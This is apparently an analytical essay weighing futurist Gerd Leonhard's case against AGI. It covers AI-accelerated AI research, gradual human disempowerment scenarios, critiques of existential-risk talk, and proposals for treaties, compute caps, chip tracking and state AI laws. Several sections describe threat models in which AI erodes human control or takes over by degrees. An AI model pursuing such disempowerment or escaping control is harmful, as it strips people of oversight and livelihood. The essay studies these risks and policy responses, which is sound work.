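In October, the safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in little more than five weeks. According to figures from the safety report cited in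 the same article, AI writes over 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

Both statements can be true if they refer to different things. Suppose that writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and that AI makes it ten times faster. The project still takes 82 per cent as long as before, because everything else goes at the old speed. AI would be contributing a great deal to its successor, in Kavukcuoglu's sense, without the runaway acceleration that Bostrom feared. The pace may also have changed between the two statements, or the lab's chief may have been less precise than the safety report. Leonhard is justified in saying that AI now helps to build AI, but whether this is shortening the time left to react is still unsettled.

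### Losing influence without a takeover

Leonhard's last argument would hold even if every machine followed its instructions. In the El País keynote, he warns that companies will treat the dehumanisation of their workforce as a profitable "feature" rather than a bug. OpenAI's definition of AGI gives him a basis for this warning because it measures AGI by the paid work that machines could do better than people. On that reading, the purpose of AGI is to replace workers. He combines this warning with his older fear that people will depend on machines so much that they can no longer overrule them.

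In September 2026 he found a scenario that joins the two. Leonhard (2026) passes on a text by Ron Bodkin in *How AI Could End Humanity*, adding little beyond calling it a "5* must-read" and "very astute". In Bodkin's scenario, executives, politicians and generals who follow their AI advisers outcompete those who overrule them. AI takes over more and more jobs, and the businesses that run on it outbid people for land, energy and water. Eventually people can't afford what they need to live, and the poorest die first, without any machine escaping or rebelling.

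Bodkin builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which starts with the question of why economies and states serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems depend on human work, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them reasonably productive and content, but it would have much less reason to care what they want if it lived on taxes from AI companies instead.

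Firms that keep people in charge would lose business to firms that don't. The state might step in, but companies that have grown rich on AI could use some of their money to influence the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain wealthy through redistribution or ownership of capital but no longer decide much, and a harsher one, in which they can't meet basic needs. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

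Their paper describes mechanisms and does not measure whether the process has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The criticism has some force, because people losing their livelihoods can still vote, strike and riot for a long time before they become powerless. Leonhard also makes a stronger claim than Kulveit and colleagues, who write that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction". He recommends Bodkin's text as showing "how exactly" too much AI "will" lead to humanity's demise.

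Gradual disempowerment is hard to reconcile with his rule of accepting AI and refusing AGI. A society could lose its influence through thousands of ordinary decisions to replace an accountant or follow a program's advice, even if it used only systems that Leonhard classes as "AI: Yes, but". If he takes this scenario seriously, he needs a limit on how much people hand over to machines, which a ban on AGI would not provide.

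### Does AGI distract from the AI already in use?

The strongest objection to Leonhard's emphasis comes from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, its 2025 position paper, argues that talk of AGI draws attention and money away from systems that already need governing. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously too, but it objects that many people treat AGI as inevitable, so the debate turns to making it safe and nobody asks whether society wants it.

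They also object to multiplying even a one per cent chance of extinction by countless future generations, because the result is so large that it outweighs any present injustice. And they point out that a company can be sued this year for discrimination by an algorithm, but can discuss extinction more comfortably, because either AI stays controllable and the profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter.

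Academic work gives them some support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that the papers often failed to substantiate their bold claims. Many defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness. Bareis and colleagues conclude that such speculation harms efforts to regulate the damage AI does now. However, they searched the literature in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and Russell's argument does not rely on consciousness.

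Leonhard has a good reply to much of this. He argues that people can decide not to build AGI, so he has never treated it as inevitable, and he doesn't multiply probabilities by future generations. He was also complaining about privacy and unaccountable companies years before he gave talks on AGI. In *Gerd Leonhard Keynote Metafuturo 2026* (2026), his account of the Barcelona talk, he warns that a handful of companies could gain enormous influence over what people see, know and decide.

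The objection still applies to how he divides his attention. When Müller asked whether people understood the dangers of superintelligence, Leonhard answered that it would probably take a major incident to change their minds, such as a financial system crash that lasts for weeks or a long air traffic control failure that brings down many planes. Badly supervised software of the kind already in use could cause either disaster without AGI, and the rules AlgorithmWatch is asking for are the most likely to prevent them.

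## What does he want done, and could it work?

Leonhard wants the world to agree on rules for AI before anyone builds AGI. He has proposed a treaty, a global body, a legal limit on chips, an oath for inventors and a large shift of money towards people. He rarely gives any of these more than a few sentences, so the best way to judge them is to compare them with past treaties and other people's fuller plans.

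### Does he want a ban?

Leonhard wrote "AGI: NO, unless…" on a July 2024 slide and added an asterisk, but no footnote. Elsewhere in the deck he asks whether people could "relinquish" the possibility of AGI, a word he takes from Bill Joy, who proposed in 2000 to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Relinquishing AGI would mean banning it, but Leonhard also quotes a definition of the precautionary principle, which calls only for pausing and reviewing before adopting something that may prove disastrous.

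In November 2025 he told Müller that people should not build a superintelligence. A few answers later, when Müller asked for a proposal, he said that "godlike" AI should be subject to strict global rules. These could include a prohibition, but he did not say so. He is clearer about the order on the 2026 page for his film *Look Up Now*, where he asks for global agreement on what AI may do, what it may not do and who is in charge "before we look at building an AGI".

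Leonhard wants something close to a ban on superintelligence, and a moratorium on AGI until certain conditions are met. The conditions he names are all political. He doesn't say that developers must first show they can control an AGI. Read literally, his rule would allow one that nobody knew how to control, as long as every government had agreed to it. He can't want that, given how much of his case rests on loss of control.

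Other people have written conditions that could complete Leonhard's "unless". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. They suggest lifting their own proposed halt only after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems.

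### Do his precedents fit?

Leonhard calls for a new "NPT moment", a reference to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says history proves that humanity can press pause. His examples are nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, and human cloning and genome editing.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. Inspectors can enforce this because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and easier to track than knowledge. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and acquired weapons, and North Korea left it.

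The nuclear powers did not need to trust each other to want such a treaty. A speaker in Marketplace's *reimagining the long term alignment of human and ai advancements* (2025) argues that they came to support it because they could not keep track of what everyone else might do with the weapons. The United States and China could reach the same conclusion about AI. But the treaty protected the position of the states that were ahead, whereas Leonhard wants nobody to have AGI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to what he wants, since it bans the weapons for all its members. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing.

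Glenn (2026) adds that inspectors would face a new difficulty with AGI, because uranium "cannot re-write its own atomic code", is not smarter than people, and behaves in ways that physicists understand.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Only a few companies made most of them, substitutes were feasible, and members restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they found unexpected emissions of one banned chemical, and they later traced much of them to eastern China. The AI industry also depends on a few suppliers, and Aguirre argues that it has a substitute, because tools short of AGI could deliver almost everything people want. The companies disagree. They hope to capture part of the $100 trillion the world produces each year by replacing labour, which would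 bring them more than any refrigerant maker stood to gain.

Cloning and genome editing are the weakest of the three precedents. There is no binding worldwide treaty on either, only national laws, professional rules and widespread revulsion. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The norm against editing embryos survived, but few people had much to gain by breaking it. Leonhard told Müller that the law lets doctors edit genes for therapy but not to breed a "superbaby". That distinction is hard to apply to a general AI model because it depends on purpose, and such a model can serve many purposes at once. Aguirre observes that armies chose not to breed cloned soldiers, and that major powers have rarely been stopped from developing a technology they strongly want.

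### Who would run Mission Control?

Leonhard wants a body he calls "Mission Control for Humanity" to decide what AI may do. He has not said who would sit on it or how it would overrule a government. He told Müller that the United Nations has lost relevance and might first have to be set up afresh, but that he sees no other institution for the job. In *The Rise of The Bad Future and Europe’s New Mandate to Lead* (2026), he describes an American leadership that treats global cooperation as useless, and he wants Europe to lead instead. Even if Europe sets an example, it can't stop an American or Chinese lab from training a model in its own country.

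Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project and chairs a panel on AGI for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, has worked out what such a body might look like. He proposes an observatory to give governments early warning, an international system for certifying AGI as secure, and a UN convention with stricter rules for riskier systems and red lines no developer may cross. He also wants a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible. Under his plan, national licensing and the agency would have to be in place before anyone released an AGI on the internet.

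The problem is how long a treaty could take. The Millennium Project's *GDC submission*, written for the UN's Global Digital Compact, estimates that an AGI treaty and the system to govern it could take "ten, twenty, or more years". Leonhard told Müller that 2030 might already be too late.

Scher and colleagues would start with the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. These would form an executive council, bring in other states with offers of security and access to AI, and pressure those that refused. They think China and the other states are both needed, because if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and if only those two countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. This plan is more realistic than rebuilding the UN, but it is far from what Leonhard's phrase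 suggests, because two governments would decide for humanity, and he accuses one of them of putting might before purpose.

### Capping the chips

Leonhard made his most concrete proposal when Müller asked whether it was too late to regulate. He said the law could limit the performance of the chips that make a superintelligence possible. He compared this to nuclear reactors, which he said may not be put to civil use if they produce a certain kind of plutonium. The interview ran in a sponsored supplement, and Müller did not ask how the limit would work.

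Limiting the speed of each chip would not be enough, because labs train large models on many thousands of chips at once. If the law halved the speed of each chip, a lab could buy twice as many. It would spend more on electricity and on the connections between chips, and lose some efficiency, but it could still train the model.

That is why Aguirre limits the total. He counts compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. He would allow at most 10²⁷ FLOP to go into any AI model's output, including training, and would let no model run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The total restricts how capable a model can become, and the speed limit restricts how much it can do before people have time to react. He roughly equates the speed limit to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A system running that fast would reach the total in under four months.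 When he proposed the figures in March 2025, no existing model had used 10²⁷ FLOP.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because hardware, unlike software, can't be copied. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Chips can also carry security features like those that make a stolen phone useless. One feature would reveal where a chip is. An official station would send the chip a message, and the chip would return a signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Another feature would shut a chip down unless its owner kept renewing a licence.

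But he means these caps to prevent superintelligence, and he concedes that unless they are quite low, they are unlikely to prevent an AGI that could do serious harm. To prevent such an AGI, he relies on licensing and on strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if nobody can prove they were careless. Strict liability would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Leonhard also described his chip limit as a measure against superintelligence, so "AGI: NO" would need more than that limit.

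MIRI's draft agreement is much stricter because it is meant to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute to train as the upper limit allows.

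| | Leonhard | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the rule limits | Performance of each chip | Total compute and speed of each model | Compute in each training run, and some research |
| Ceiling | No figure given | 10²⁷ FLOP in total, 10²⁰ per second | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who would check | Not specified | Regulators, with the help of a few hardware companies | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |

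Existing models would stay in use. To check that nobody was secretly training a new one, member states would have to find the world's AI chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. By Aguirre's conversion, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level, which helps explain why the limit is so low. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites, to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

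Scher and colleagues admit that the halt could last for decades, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse the surveillance. They think the plan would work technically if states adopted it now, but that the political will does not exist.

Smuggling is another obstacle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At MIRI's price for an H100, that would buy about 96,000, almost enough to reach Aguirre's speed limit if one buyer had them all. Customs officers were only enforcing export controls, though, and had no right to inspect Chinese data centres.

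### A limit that loosens by itself

Any fixed cap weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times Aguirre's limit today would fit under it in about two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought roughly two years' worth of improvement.

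The price of using AI is falling faster still. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* gives the example of a PhD-level science exam. Scoring 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

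These are prices for running models, and they reflect competition and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms, so a cap on training would not lose its force 13 times over in a year. They matter more for Leonhard's cap and Aguirre's speed limit. If a dangerous capability needs a warehouse of chips when it first appears and a single rack two years later, regulators will have far more places to watch. (Epoch AI also finds that the fall slows with time, from 75-fold a year just after a capability appears to about fivefold two years later.)

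MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to stop better algorithms from undoing the cap. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers among them. This would write Joy's relinquishment into law. Leonhard has raised relinquishment as a question, but it is much harder to ask an audience to support a ban on research than a limit on chips.

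Regulators also have little time to react once a new capability is public. According to the tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the best downloadable model in June, the Chinese GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind the closed models, down from nearly ten months around the end of 2024. The true gap is longer because the labs have unreleased models. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so a treaty that waited for proof of danger could come too late. Scher and colleagues and Aguirre all want to stop before anyone trains such a system. Aguirre adds that once a company has paid for one, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will want to steal it.

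### An oath and a bigger budget

Leonhard's "Technocratic Oath" would have inventors and technology leaders promise to design all their products to benefit "humanity and the planet". Doctors also swear oaths, but a medical board can revoke a doctor's licence, whereas Leonhard names no penalty. His promise is also so broad that the companies he fears could readily sign it. OpenAI's charter already commits it to building AGI "that benefits all of humanity", as Aguirre notes. In *The AI Emergency*, Leonhard (2026) is certain that the labs will not regulate themselves, so there is little reason to expect much from a voluntary oath. Aguirre's strict liability would do more, because it applies whether or not the developer is sincere.

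He bases his demand for money on a claim in *Look Up Now* that 98 per cent of global investment goes into making AI more powerful and 2 per cent into alignment, ethics and "human and natural capital". He gives no source, and no published estimate appears to support the claim. It is also unclear what he is counting. If human capital includes education, the share must be far above 2 per cent, since governments spend trillions of dollars a year on schools, but it could well be lower if he means only research on alignment.

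By October 2026 Leonhard had dropped the percentages. He then wrote that "a mere pittance" was left for restructuring work, education and basic capital, and asked for a much higher share. In his account of the Barcelona keynote, he wants the world to invest "equally" in technology and humanity, but he doesn't say who would pay. Alignment research is the part of the budget most relevant to AGI, because the conditions Scher and colleagues set for ending a halt depend on its results. Money for schools and retraining would help people through the transition but would not make an AGI easier to control.

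### What the law requires now

No American state has gone as far as Leonhard wants. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will also have to publish frameworks, and must report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the law's revenue threshold.

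Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors and incident reports would give any future treaty body something to build on. But none of the three laws forbids AGI, so a company could legally build it in all three states if it published its safety plans, passed its audits and reported incidents.

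The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, but Aguirre points out that it doesn't count AGI or superintelligence among the unacceptable risks and that it exempts military systems. The Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. At that pace, an AGI ban proposed in December 2026 would become law in mid-2030.
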